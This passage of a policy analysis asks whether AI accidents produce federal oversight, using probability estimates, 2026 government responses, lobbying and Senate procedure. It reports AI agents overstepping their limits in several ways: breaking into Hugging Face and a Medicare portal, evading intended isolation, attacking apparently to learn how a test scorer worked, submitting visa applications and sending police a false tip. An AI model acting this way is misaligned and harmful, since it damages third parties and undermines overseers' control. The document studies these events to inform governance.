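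However, some laws pass without a disaster, so people who want oversight don't have to wait for one. *History of Federal Regulation* lists the Orphan Drug Act of 1983, which encourages companies to develop treatments for rare diseases, among major drug laws. The frontier AI laws in Europe, California and New York also passed before any AI accident on the scale of the Elixir Sulfanilamide poisonings.

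### Multiplying the chances

Someone can find every step of the argument plausible and still be wrong to expect a law. Suppose an unsafe system is released and the chances are as follows, each assuming that the previous steps have happened. The values are invented:

- 0.9 that the harm is visible while people can still respond
- 0.8 that the public and officials trace it to the AI system
- 0.7 that it reaches the agenda of Congress
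- 0.3 that a bill survives to become law

The chance of a federal law is then

0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.3 ≈ 0.15.

The first three steps together have a chance of about 0.5, so about half of such accidents would put AI on the agenda of Congress. Even if most people then wanted oversight, it would still fail 70% of the time. Oversight is therefore an unlikely result of an accident, though it may be the natural response.

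The last number, a bill's chance of survival, matters most here. Doubling it would raise the total from 0.15 to 0.30, whereas making the harm certain to be visible would raise the total only to 0.17. This is a decent argument for doing the political work before an accident. One reader of Elmore's post suggested keeping proposals ready and building relationships with officials in advance. *Preparing for a warning shot* says that almost nobody is working on how to prepare, and the research agenda *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) still lists what makes people respond effectively to such events as an open question.

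Several accidents would improve the odds of a law, though perhaps by less than expected. If five accidents each had an independent 0.15 chance of leading to a law, the chance that at least one did would be about 56%. But the same senators and lobbyists may block every bill. Suppose there is a 0.3 chance that Congress can pass a law at all, and that its ability to do so doesn't change from one accident to the next. Five accidents would then almost certainly put AI on the agenda, but the chance of a law would be only about 29%. The actual chance is probably between these two figures, since repeated accidents can also change votes.

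A truly enormous disaster would raise most of these numbers. It would also be a terrible way to find out whether the argument works.

### Too late, or aimed at the wrong stage

The fourth premise requires the law to come in time, which the chain above leaves out. If Congress acted as fast as it did in 1938, a law would pass eight months after the accident, and the FRONTIER Act's one-year wait for the first frameworks and audits would bring the total to 20 months. On the timetable of the 1958 aviation law, the total would be 38 months. Alder could complete three of its six-month training runs in the shorter period and six in the longer one.

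Officials can sometimes move faster under powers they already have. Carlsmith notes that some decisions, such as product recalls, can be quick, and the Commerce Department's June letter took two Anthropic models offline almost immediately. But he worries that if AI systems speed up their own development, society will have less time to learn from failures. In *What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction from AI?*, Charbel-Raphaël (2024) suggests that there may be a point after which catastrophe is inevitable, and that people might pass it without noticing. If so, even a law passed quickly could come too late.

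A timely law can also cover the wrong thing. Legislators tend to write rules for the accident they have just seen, so they may respond to an unsafe deployment by regulating only deployment. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* gives the example of armed police robots, where the public might blame the manufacturer or the police department and ignore the companies that developed the underlying AI. Congress might also pass a law that changes little. DeLeo and colleagues point out that many laws passed after disasters only increase funding for existing programmes. For AI, that could mean a bigger testing budget and no new duties for developers.

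If half of the laws in the example came in time, and half of those covered training, the chance of useful oversight of training would fall to 0.15 × 0.5 × 0.5, or about 4%.

The drug laws are a reason to think the last of these numbers could be higher. The elixir killed people after it went on sale, and Congress responded with a duty that applied before any sale. The 1962 amendments covered an even earlier stage by strengthening the FDA's control over the testing of experimental drugs on people. In both cases, reformers persuaded legislators that officials had to see the evidence before the public took the drug. For AI training, reformers would have to persuade legislators that the danger can begin before there is a product to sell.

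## How governments responded to the AI incidents of 2026

In 2026, AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic broke into outside organisations' computer systems or misused their websites. The known cases happened while the companies were testing or training models, so they differ somewhat from the unsafe deployments that the argument starts from. But they showed publicly that a model can do harm before anyone sells it, and governments on three continents reacted. The incidents are therefore a fair but imperfect test of whether unsafe conduct leads to oversight.

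### The incidents

| Incident | Date | Known harm | Delay before disclosure | Where it arose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic models get into three organisations | From April | Unauthorised access | Up to about four months | Testing |
| An Anthropic model submits visa applications | May and August | 20 applications, none processed | Up to five months | Testing |
| An OpenAI agent breaks into an Australian Medicare portal | June 19 | Access to non-public data; no sign of patient records | 83 days | Internal run, in testing or training |
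| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face | July 11–13 | Unauthorised access | 3 days by Hugging Face, 8 by OpenAI | Testing |

The Hugging Face breach involved the most agents. METR's investigation found that about 1,200 agents had been exchanging messages, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from each other, and that about 700 joined the attack without any human telling them to. METR thinks the attack was mainly a way to find out how the test's automatic scorer worked. Hugging Face announced the break-in on July 16, but OpenAI didn't work out that its own agents were probably responsible until July 20.

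The Australian case took much longer to come out. OpenAI had asked an internal agent without the usual safeguards of its public models to research medical spending. The agent failed to get non-public data from one government agency, then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses documents tabled in parliament to reconstruct what followed. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by August 12, during a review of billions of test and training runs. It waited until September 10 to email Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, and used an inbox meant for security tips from the public. Staff saw the email about 36 hours later, and the news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office.

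On July 30, Anthropic disclosed that its models had got into three outside organisations during cybersecurity tests, in some cases as early as April. In October it reported that a model under test had submitted 20 visa applications through the State Department's public web form. An Anthropic model had also sent Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide. Anthropic discovered both the visa and police cases in late September and told the State Department on October 8. The department said nobody had compromised its systems.

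Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's executive vice-president for technology, told a panel of experts on October 9 that Google DeepMind, Meta and some independent evaluators had also lost control of agents. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* does not report when these cases happened or what damage they caused. Most official responses concerned only OpenAI and Anthropic.

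There are probably more incidents than these. OpenAI has told over 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. In October, OpenAI was spending more than $500,000 a day to have its models search about 50 petabytes of data for other incidents.

### The responses by date and force

| Date | Response | Force | Did the incidents cause it? |
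|---|---|---|---|
| July 6 | Illinois's frontier law | Statute | No, the governor signed it before the companies disclosed them |
| July 23 | AI Kill Switch Act and FRONTIER Act | Bills | At most in part |
| August 29 | First EU requests for information on model safety | Legally binding requests | Unclear; the power dates from August 2 |
| September | Senator Hawley's inquiry into OpenAI | Senate inquiry | Yes |
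| September | Australia's rapid review | Advice to the government | Yes |
| October 6 | Australian parliamentary hearing | Public questioning | Partly; the committee is older |
| October 9 | White House instruction to report incidents | No stated penalty | Yes |
| October 14 | Federal Trade Commission subpoenas | Binding demands for documents | Partly; the investigation is older |
| November 6 | Further EU questions about the incidents | Requests for information | Yes |
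| November 10 | Australian plan for a regulator and compulsory reporting | Promise of a bill in 2027 | Yes |
| November 10 | American AI Security Act | Bill | Probably in part |
| November 19 | House AI Safety and Innovation Caucus | None | Yes, according to its founders |

By early December, no government was publicly known to have fined a company, ordered one to stop a training run or passed a law because of these incidents. The most forceful responses were demands for information, which officials made under existing powers.

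### Washington

Within a day of Anthropic's report to the State Department, the White House's Super Intelligence Force told all AI companies to disclose incidents immediately and repair the harm. Its leaders said this was "not optional". Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026) noted in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* that the force had not explained how it would enforce the instruction or what the penalties would be. The force's leaders mentioned the voluntary White House Accord but no statute.

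The force adopted its charter on October 15, which started a 120-day clock ending on February 12. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that the force agreed to commission a study of AI risk covering cybersecurity, biosecurity and the control of models. One of its leaders, the defence official Emil Michael, is to build a system for companies to report breaches. The force didn't discuss any new laws or rules at the meeting. The administration had clearly become less relaxed about the companies since June, but it still hadn't created a federal reporting rule that a court could enforce.

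The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has more legal power but a narrower subject, as it can act against unfair or deceptive treatment of consumers. *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026) reports that the agency's demands to OpenAI and Anthropic run to more than 50 pages each and cover security incidents, safeguards, privacy policies and marketing materials. The agency also plans to make senior executives testify. The marketing materials could matter if a company advertised safeguards it didn't have, but a case about a false claim would not establish how a company should contain an agent during training.

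FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson went further in September, publicly suggesting that developers should be liable when agents they instruct in cybersecurity tests end up hacking someone, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms*. This is only a suggestion so far, but such liability would give companies a reason to take more care during testing, much like the higher share of losses in the delay example.

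Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach in September. He and Richard Blumenthal also used the incidents to press for a vote on the compulsory testing bill they had introduced a year earlier. In a letter to congressional leaders, they argued that the agents' attacks had "removed lingering doubts" about the danger (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). They didn't get the vote. Speaker Mike Johnson said Congress shouldn't rush AI legislation, and the House left for a six-week recess that lasted until after the election.

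### Brussels and Canberra

The EU could act under a law it had already passed. In late August, its AI Office sent developers of some of the most advanced models binding questions about security, outside testing and monitoring. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* notes that a company can be fined for an incomplete or misleading answer.

Accounts differ on whether the incidents prompted these questions. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report, links the requests to the Hugging Face breach and Anthropic's three cases, and says the office had found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient. Virkkunen described the first requests in more general terms. On November 6 the office sent both companies further questions that were definitely about the incidents, including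 how many there had been and which had happened in Europe.

Virkkunen said that the companies had filed incident reports, as the AI Act requires, but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. In ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), she explained that the companies sometimes don't know what their agents are doing. This weakens any reporting rule, American or European, because companies can't report incidents they don't know about.

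Lawyers also dispute whether the Act covers a model that a company is still testing. A Commission official told reporters that the rules don't apply during testing, but do apply once a model escapes and affects the EU market, as in the Hugging Face case. Under that reading, the Commission can investigate an escape, but the Act requires little to prevent one, because the duties begin only after containment has failed.

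Australia's response is the clearest example of an incident leading to a policy. The OpenAI agent had apparently broken no Australian law, and the federal police had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. The government ordered a rapid review in September. On November 10, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations and promised a regulator that could evaluate models independently and impose significant penalties. The regulator's remit includes security controls throughout development as well as deployment, according to Reuters' *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*.

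Meanwhile, Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary committee hearing on October 6 that the company's response "was not good enough". He agreed that Australia might never have discovered the breach if OpenAI hadn't sent the email. The committee then recommended placing independent experts inside the leading companies. It also wanted companies to give security agencies early access to new models as a condition of training them in Australia, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026). Such a condition would give a government some control over training, but a company could avoid it by training elsewhere.

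None of this is binding yet. According to EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026), the review recommends that officials "consider" reporting requirements and sets no start date. The government plans to introduce its AI bill in 2027. It seems to have considered companies' incentives to look for incidents, because those that report promptly are expected to get some protection from penalties.

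### What had started earlier

Much of this government action was under way before the incidents were disclosed. The Illinois and New York laws and the EU's enforcement date were already settled, and the FRONTIER Act grew out of a draft from June. Walker (2026) reports in *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs* that the FTC's investigation had begun before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach.

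Australia had also started work on AI oversight before its government learned of the Medicare breach. Its parliament had set up the AI committee a month earlier, in August, and Albanese and two of his ministers had already announced national AI standards in *AI in Australia's interests*. The breach gave them a reason to add compulsory incident reporting and possible criminal penalties.

It is harder to tell whether the AI Kill Switch Act was a response to the incidents. It was introduced two days after OpenAI's disclosure, which is very little time to write a bill. It also leaves out incidents in structured testing, which a drafter with the Hugging Face breach in mind would very likely have covered. The sponsors had probably written most of it beforehand and saw a good moment to introduce it.

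The incidents did more to speed up existing plans and draw attention to them than to produce new ones. This is roughly the pattern Kingdon described, in which people take policies they have already prepared and attach them to a new problem. The main exceptions are the Australian review, the White House's reporting instruction and the EU's November questions, which are hard to imagine without the incidents.

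### Calls for rules from inside the industry

People in the industry were asking for rules during the same months. AI company employees did so in a July letter, and OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules on September 9. Around that time, an Anthropic researcher resigned and warned that AI could kill everyone within a decade. Amodei published his essay urging a slower pace on September 12. WLRN reports that Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, agreed with him.

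President Trump rejected the idea two days later. He asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would bankrupt them, and called the claim that AI would take over the world a "hoax". It is reasonable to suspect that large companies ask for regulation to hurt smaller rivals, but they may also ask because, as in the delay example, a company loses less by holding back when its rivals must do the same.

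OpenAI and Anthropic both told the Australian committee that they would welcome compulsory reporting of breaches by their agents, but this is one of the lightest duties a government could impose. They may be much less willing to accept a requirement to get approval before training.

### The midterms and the next Congress

On November 3, Democrats won both chambers of Congress. They will have at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to Lau and colleagues. In one exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, and voters passed more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centres, as Crowell & Moring report. The poll question combined AI with data centres, and someone worried about electricity bills may have no view on how OpenAI tests its agents, so the result is weaker evidence of demand for frontier safety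 rules than it first appears.

The AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which House members launched on November 19, is more directly about safety. *Reps. Whitesides, Moran, and Beyer Launch First Congressional Caucus Focused on AI* (Office of Rep. George Whitesides, 2026) cites the Hugging Face and Anthropic incidents as reasons for founding it. The caucus plans to endorse and draft bills, and to have developers, experts and officials brief members after serious incidents. A caucus can't pass bills or issue subpoenas, but seven of the 26 founding members are Republicans. *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns* (Smalley, 2026) considers this notable given the White House's opposition to regulation. One of the three co-chairs, Nathaniel Moran, is also a Republican. The members agree more about the problem than about the remedy, as they include sponsors of both the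 FRONTIER Act and the superintelligence ban.

Other plans are less settled. Incoming Democratic chairs have promised to investigate AI companies, and are likely to examine how the companies handled incident disclosures. Hakeem Jeffries, who is set to become Speaker, hasn't ruled out a special committee on AI, but some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against it to protect their jurisdictions. Ted Lieu, whom House Democrats elected caucus chair in November, is drafting a bill on testing, audits and disclosure. He also wants the kill switch bill passed before the current Congress ends, according to Broadband Breakfast.

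A bill needs 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, so if every Democrat supported it, four Republicans would have to join them. Overriding a presidential veto would take 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House, so 11 Republican senators and 31 Republican representatives would have to join the Democrats. Rob Wiblin of the careers non-profit 80,000 Hours, who wants strong rules, thinks an AI bill could probably get 60 votes, but that overriding a veto would be hard without weakening the bill a lot. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, he sees signs of larger majorities for compulsory incident reporting, protection for whistleblowers and kill switches. These measures are all much milder than requiring approval for training runs.

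### How well the argument held up

The harm was visible and came early, as the argument requires, but the public often learned of it only because a company chose to disclose it. Hugging Face discovered its own break-in, while Services Australia learned of the Medicare breach from OpenAI, almost three months late. A company that investigated less thoroughly, or didn't disclose what it found, might have avoided scrutiny.

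Tracing the harm to its source was easier than Holly Elmore's intensive-care example suggests, because OpenAI and Anthropic, which had most of the evidence, admitted that their models were responsible. A company might not be as candid after an accident that killed people and exposed it to enormous lawsuits.

CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* reported an autumn poll in which 64% of American adults thought AI was developing too fast, and eight in ten thought it very or extremely important for the government to keep it under human control. The incidents alone can't explain this public demand for control, since employees and executives were also issuing warnings at the time.

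In the United States, demand for regulation has not yet produced a law. In the invented example, the first three steps, from visible harm to the agenda of Congress, had a combined chance of about 0.5. All three have now happened, which would leave a 0.3 chance that a bill survives. The harm was mild, which is a reason to lower that estimate. Nobody died, and Albanese himself called the Medicare hack minor. Control of Congress has also changed, which is a reason to raise it, though Trump can still veto any bill that passes.

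Much of the American response also targets the wrong stage. The American AI Security Act, from Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler, would have the National Security Agency review powerful models before their first release, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. Such a review would have come too late to prevent the attack on Hugging Face, because the agents were running on a model that OpenAI hadn't released. Incident reporting fits the events better, but it starts after the harm. Australia's proposed regulator is a closer fit because its remit covers development.

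Less than five months passed between the Hugging Face breach and early December, and the House was in recess for six weeks of that time. If Congress moved at the pace it did for the 1938 drug law, it would pass a statute in March 2027. At the pace of the 1958 aviation law, it would pass one in September 2028.

Suppose someone thought in July that the incidents had a 50% chance of eventually leading to a federal law, and that such a law, if it came, had a 10% chance of passing within five months. If no law had passed by December, their estimate should fall only to 0.45 ÷ 0.95, or about 47%. If they also thought such a law had a 60% chance of passing by the end of 2027, and none had, their estimate should fall to about 29%.

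## How lobbying, Congress and the fight over state laws stop federal rules

A bill in Congress has to get through every stage, so its opponents need to stop it at only one. Political scientists call a stage where one person or group can stop a bill a veto point. Suppose an AI safety bill faces five veto points and has an 80% chance of surviving each. Its chance of becoming law is 0.8^5, or about 33%. If supporters make sure it survives one stage, that chance rises only to 41%. If opponents cut its chance at one stage to 20%, its chance of becoming law falls to 8%. The same effort therefore tends to have more effect when it is used to block a bill than to pass one, which helps to explain why AI bills with supporters in both parties made no progress in 2026.

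### Who has a reason to organise

The economist Mancur Olson explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) why small groups often beat much larger ones in politics. Imagine a law that would cost five AI companies $2 billion each and be worth $200 to each of 100 million households. The public would gain $20 billion and the companies would lose $10 billion, so the law looks worthwhile. But a company that could lower the law's chances by 5 percentage points would save 0.05 × $2 billion = $100 million on average, so it could sensibly spend $20 million to do so. A household whose donation raised the law's chances by one in a million would gain a fiftieth of a cent on average, and if the law passed, it would get the full $200 even if it had donated nothing.

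Companies can also free-ride on each other's lobbying. But with only five companies, everyone notices who hasn't paid, and one may have enough at stake to fund the whole campaign itself.

Frontier AI fits Olson's account only partly, because both supporters and opponents of federal rules have concentrated money. Anthropic has paid for much of the campaign for these rules, even though they would bind it. It may expect to lose less than its rivals from rules it already partly follows. Its leaders may also believe what they say about the danger, a motive Olson's account leaves out because it counts only financial gains.

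### What the money bought

Companies can spend money on persuading officials (lobbying) or on elections. In their federal disclosures for 2024, Meta reported spending about $24 million on lobbying, OpenAI about $1.8 million and Anthropic about $0.7 million. These totals cover lobbying on all issues, including taxes and privacy, so they give little indication of how much was spent on lobbying over frontier safety rules.

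Lobbyists often try to change a law rather than stop it. The reporter Rebecca Kern said in Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026) that OpenAI and Anthropic had helped to shape the New York and Illinois laws, so a federal bill modelled on them would meet less resistance from industry. Lobbying sometimes fails. In 2026 the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, asked Connecticut's governor to veto a broad AI bill, but he signed it.

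The election money went mostly through super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited amounts as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. The two main AI networks are Leading the Future, which wants light federal rules to replace state ones, and Public First, which wants stricter oversight. The fundraising figures below come from Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*, and the spending figures and election results come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*.

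| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Known backers | OpenAI's president Greg Brockman; the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz | Anthropic; its chief executive Dario Amodei |
| Raised before the election | $125 million | $80 million (by Public First Action), half from Anthropic |
| Spent on the midterms | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Candidates for Congress who won | 41 of 48, with two races uncalled | 10 of 17 |

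Leading the Future also has a non-profit arm that can run issue advertisements without naming its donors (HR NEWS, 2026, *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms*), so the published totals probably miss some of the spending. Meta set up a separate super PAC, the American Technology Excellence Project. It aims partly to counter state AI regulation, according to Gold (2025) in *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads*, so results in Congress are a poor measure of its success.

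The most expensive race was a Democratic primary in New York City in June. Alex Bores, who had sponsored New York's RAISE Act, lost after Leading the Future spent about $8 million against him and Public First spent $15 million supporting him. In November, Public First could cite the House victories of two state legislators who had written AI laws, Scott Wiener of California and Manny Rutinel of Colorado. Leading the Future's worst result was in South Carolina, where Senator Darline Graham lost a heavily Republican state. NDTV Profit reported that the network spent more than $4.1 million on her, while Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler (2026), in *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning*, counted $4.8 million from a closely linked super PAC.

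### What election results say about influence

Leading the Future's 41 wins from 48 candidates are weak evidence of its influence, because about as many might have won without it. Suppose 40 of the candidates held safe seats and had a 98% chance each, and the other eight had a 25% chance each. About 41 would then be expected to win (39.2 + 2) even if the network had spent nothing. The actual races seem fairly close to this example. According to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*, which relays reporting by WIRED, most of the network's candidates in competitive races lost, and most of its contributions went to people already expected to win.

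Both networks also concentrated on primaries. A late October analysis by The Intercept, cited by HR NEWS, found that they had put $50.7 million into primaries and only 5% of their direct spending into contested general elections. Leading the Future considered primaries a better place to build name recognition and shape candidates' views on AI, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*.

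The Bores race is also inconclusive. Bores lost even though the side backing him spent nearly twice as much as its opponents, but nobody knows how he would have done if neither network had spent on the race. His defeat also hurt the winning side. It mobilised AI safety advocates, and Brockman withdrew a planned second donation of $25 million after a backlash from OpenAI's own employees.

A candidate's victory doesn't show that voters shared a donor's views on AI, because the advertisements were often about something else. One of Leading the Future's first advertisements promoted a Texas Republican as a Trump conservative and didn't mention AI. The winner may also not act as the donor wants. The network spent over $2 million on Byron Donalds, now Florida's governor-elect, who then came out in favour of state AI rules that its funders oppose.

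However, election results can't show the most worrying kind of influence, which is when a representative quietly drops a bill for fear of an $8 million campaign. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against large technology companies, thinks Leading the Future wanted to frighten legislators in this way. The threat may work less well after November. Alex Jacquez of the progressive group Groundwork Collective told NDTV Profit that legislators would now be much more afraid of voters than of pro-AI spending.

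The money may still matter between elections. A donor who can get a meeting may be able to weaken a bill by persuading one committee chair or a few wavering senators, without winning over a majority. After the election, a spokesman for Leading the Future pointed out that AI regulation needs 60 votes in the Senate. He was recommending a broad coalition, but the same rule lets his side block a bill with only 41 senators.

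### Bills that one senator stopped

The Senate does much of its routine business by unanimous consent. A senator asks for a bill to pass at once, and it passes if nobody objects. This saves days of debate on uncontroversial matters. A single objection blocks the request, but the bill can still take the slower route.

On September 16, John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, tried this with his AI Emergency Button Act. The bill would require anyone selling an advanced AI model in the United States to build in a way to shut it down, which the company rather than the government would control. Kennedy deliberately kept the bill narrow. He told Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, that a larger AI bill "would be impossible" before the midterms and probably until the new Congress.

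Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected. Anews reports that he thought Congress should understand the technology better before imposing broad requirements, and worried that an open-ended mandate would cover search engines and medical software. He asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into the systems that check prescriptions. Paul instead offered a bipartisan committee to study superintelligent AI and possible safeguards. Kennedy turned this down because another study could mean more delay.

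Paul's worry about scope is reasonable, since many ordinary products contain AI. A compute threshold like the one in the state laws would address most of it, because prescription software uses far less than 10^26 FLOP. But senators can't negotiate a definition during a request for unanimous consent, which takes only a few minutes, partly because it leaves no time for amendments. The procedure suits bills that senators have already agreed on.

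Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, had the same experience on September 29, when he asked the Senate to pass his Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act and Ted Cruz of Texas objected, according to Warner's office (Belmore (2026), in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill*). Two of Warner's other bills, on health-care cybersecurity and customer service at the tax agency, passed the Senate around the same time.

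Cruz's objection doesn't necessarily mean he opposes all AI safety law. He chairs the Senate Commerce Committee and was negotiating his own AI bill, so he had an ordinary reason to resist one that bypassed his committee. In November he said he hoped Republicans and Democrats would find "common ground on addressing catastrophic risk" in the next Congress.

### The Senate talks and the 60-vote rule

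Cruz was working on his bill with Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, and the talks looked promising at first. On September 10, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators might introduce a bill the following week. Four days later, *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* (Gold and Wu, 2026) described OpenAI as the talks' most consistent supporter. Meanwhile, OpenAI's president was among the largest donors to Leading the Future.

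By September 29 the talks had stopped, and Cruz and Klobuchar agreed that the committee would not act before the election. Cruz told Everett and Gold (*Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, 2026) that there was still no bipartisan agreement, so any markup would have to wait for the lame-duck session. A markup is the meeting at which a committee amends a bill and votes on it. The lame-duck session is the weeks between an election and the start of the new Congress.

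The sponsors needed support from both parties because of the filibuster. Senators can keep a debate going indefinitely unless 60 of the 100 vote to end it, so 41 can block most legislation. A bill that only one party supports usually fails, so its sponsors look for partners in the other party before they start.

Getting sixty votes in the Senate is hard but possible. On November 9, the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill on energy permits that would also protect electricity customers from the costs of data centres, Crowell & Moring report. Senators can explain that measure by pointing to voters' electricity bills. It is harder to win support for a rule about the internal use of unreleased models, and fewer people would notice if it failed.

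Some Democrats want to weaken the filibuster. Chris Van Hollen of Maryland supported changing the Senate's rules when he challenged Chuck Schumer for the party leadership, according to Vanguard's *US Senate Democrats reelect Schumer as leader despite leftist challenge* (2026). Schumer won by 38 votes to 12 on December 1, which makes an early rule change less likely.

Even if Democrats abolished the filibuster, it might not help AI bills much before 2029, because President Trump could veto whatever they passed. The bills he would sign are the ones most likely to attract Republican senators, and many of those could probably get 60 votes even with the filibuster in place. The threat of a veto also shapes bills, because sponsors take out whatever they think the president would reject. On the day Schumer won, Trump said, "We have the power of veto," and added that both sides wanted to make deals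 (WPXI's *The Latest*).

### Eight committees and a short calendar

In the House, a bill goes to every committee with jurisdiction over its subjects, and each can change, delay or ignore it. This makes broad AI bills harder to pass, because AI touches so many subjects. The Great American AI Act, a draft Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released in June, ran to 269 pages and covered research funding, cybersecurity, school curricula and worker training as well as frontier safety. As a single bill, it would have gone to as many as eight committees (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

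The sponsors therefore split it up. In July the House Science Committee approved the bills assigned to it, but by mid-September none had reached the House floor. The safety rules became the FRONTIER Act, which went to the Energy and Commerce Committee. Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November, after which the pieces could be recombined for a floor vote in December. He called the process "frustratingly slow".

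Splitting the package was probably sensible, but it made the safety rules harder to pass. In a large bill, popular items such as research money can help an unpopular one pass, because a member who wants the money has to accept the rest. Once the popular items move separately, members have no such reason to vote for the safety rules.

The Speaker also decides which bills get a vote. *Action, not vacation* (Stan, 2026) reports that on September 16, 107 House Democrats urged Speaker Mike Johnson to cancel the coming recess and hold votes on AI safety measures. Johnson didn't, so the House lost six of the roughly fifteen weeks left before its bills expired. One of the 107, Sam Liccardo of California, complained that he had never seen a serious AI bill come to the floor. He also praised Obernolte's work, so the problem wasn't simply partisan.

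John Hickenlooper, a Democratic senator from Colorado, wants to deal with the jurisdiction problem by creating a select committee on AI, which would bring the discussion into one place. Democrats formed an AI working group three years ago, and its 2024 report recommended spending at least $32 billion over three years to develop AI and put safeguards around it. Hickenlooper told the Associated Press, in a report carried by WFTV, that people think "we haven't done anything".

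Van Hollen supported the idea. Ron Wyden, who is due to chair the Finance Committee, wanted to see the details first, and Bernie Sanders didn't immediately endorse it. Cruz said that taking the subject away from his committee and others "makes no sense". Schumer hadn't taken a position by December 1, according to Lau and colleagues.

Cruz and the cautious Democrats have an interest in keeping their committees' power, but they also have a reasonable argument against a new committee. The existing committees have staff who know the relevant laws and are already drafting bills. A new committee would need months to hire people, and select committees often lack the power to send bills to the floor. If this one could only hold hearings, the existing committees could still block bills. A committee with exclusive power over frontier safety would help more, but the existing chairs would have to agree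 to give up that power.

### Why industry wants one rule

Procedure can delay a bill that most members of Congress like. The dispute over preemption (federal law overriding state law) has also kept members from agreeing on what to pass. Congress can make a federal rule a ceiling, so that states can't demand more, or a floor, so that states can add stricter duties. Most of the industry wants something close to a ceiling.

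Matt Schruers, who heads CCIA, made its case at a debate in Washington on December 1. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports his example of conflicting online safety laws, which require companies to verify users' ages but restrict the personal information they could use to do it. States may also define AI products differently. Schruers argued that small businesses bear the heaviest costs and might withdraw from some states.

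CCIA's chief economist estimated in November 2025 that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, and the estimate depends on CCIA's own assumptions about adoption and productivity. It also covers state AI laws in general, and only a few of the 131 that states enacted in 2025 apply to frontier training.

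State laws on frontier AI safety don't differ much. Those in California, New York and Illinois use the same thresholds, which exempt small businesses from most duties. OpenAI's Chris Lehane has called this approach "reverse federalism", meaning that similar state laws could create a national standard before Congress does.

The industry's better argument is that a single state could pass a strict law in the future and in practice set the rules for the whole country, because companies usually release the same model everywhere. If each of the 50 states had an independent 3% chance of passing such a law in a given year, the chance that at least one did would be 1 − 0.97^50, or about 78%. A developer that finds today's state laws easy to live with could therefore still spend heavily to get a federal ceiling on state rules.

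### Why states and safety groups refuse

A federal law that bars states from setting stricter AI rules is worth accepting if it is strong, but a weak one could leave people who want oversight with less than they have now. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported a safety group's complaint that the June draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The draft would have barred states from regulating how developers build models, but not how people use AI. The ban would have lasted three years unless Congress renewed it.

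Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator in Utah, thinks even a temporary ban would last too long. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," he said at the December debate. He thinks states can test ideas for Congress to copy, and he plans to reintroduce the safety bill that the White House helped defeat this year. But he thinks the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines, which leaves some room for a compromise on frontier models.

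Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) wants Congress to match the strongest state protections. He would let the courts use existing doctrine to resolve direct contradictions between state and federal duties. The plan would work well if Congress matched the strongest states, but any member who dislikes those protections has a reason to vote against it.

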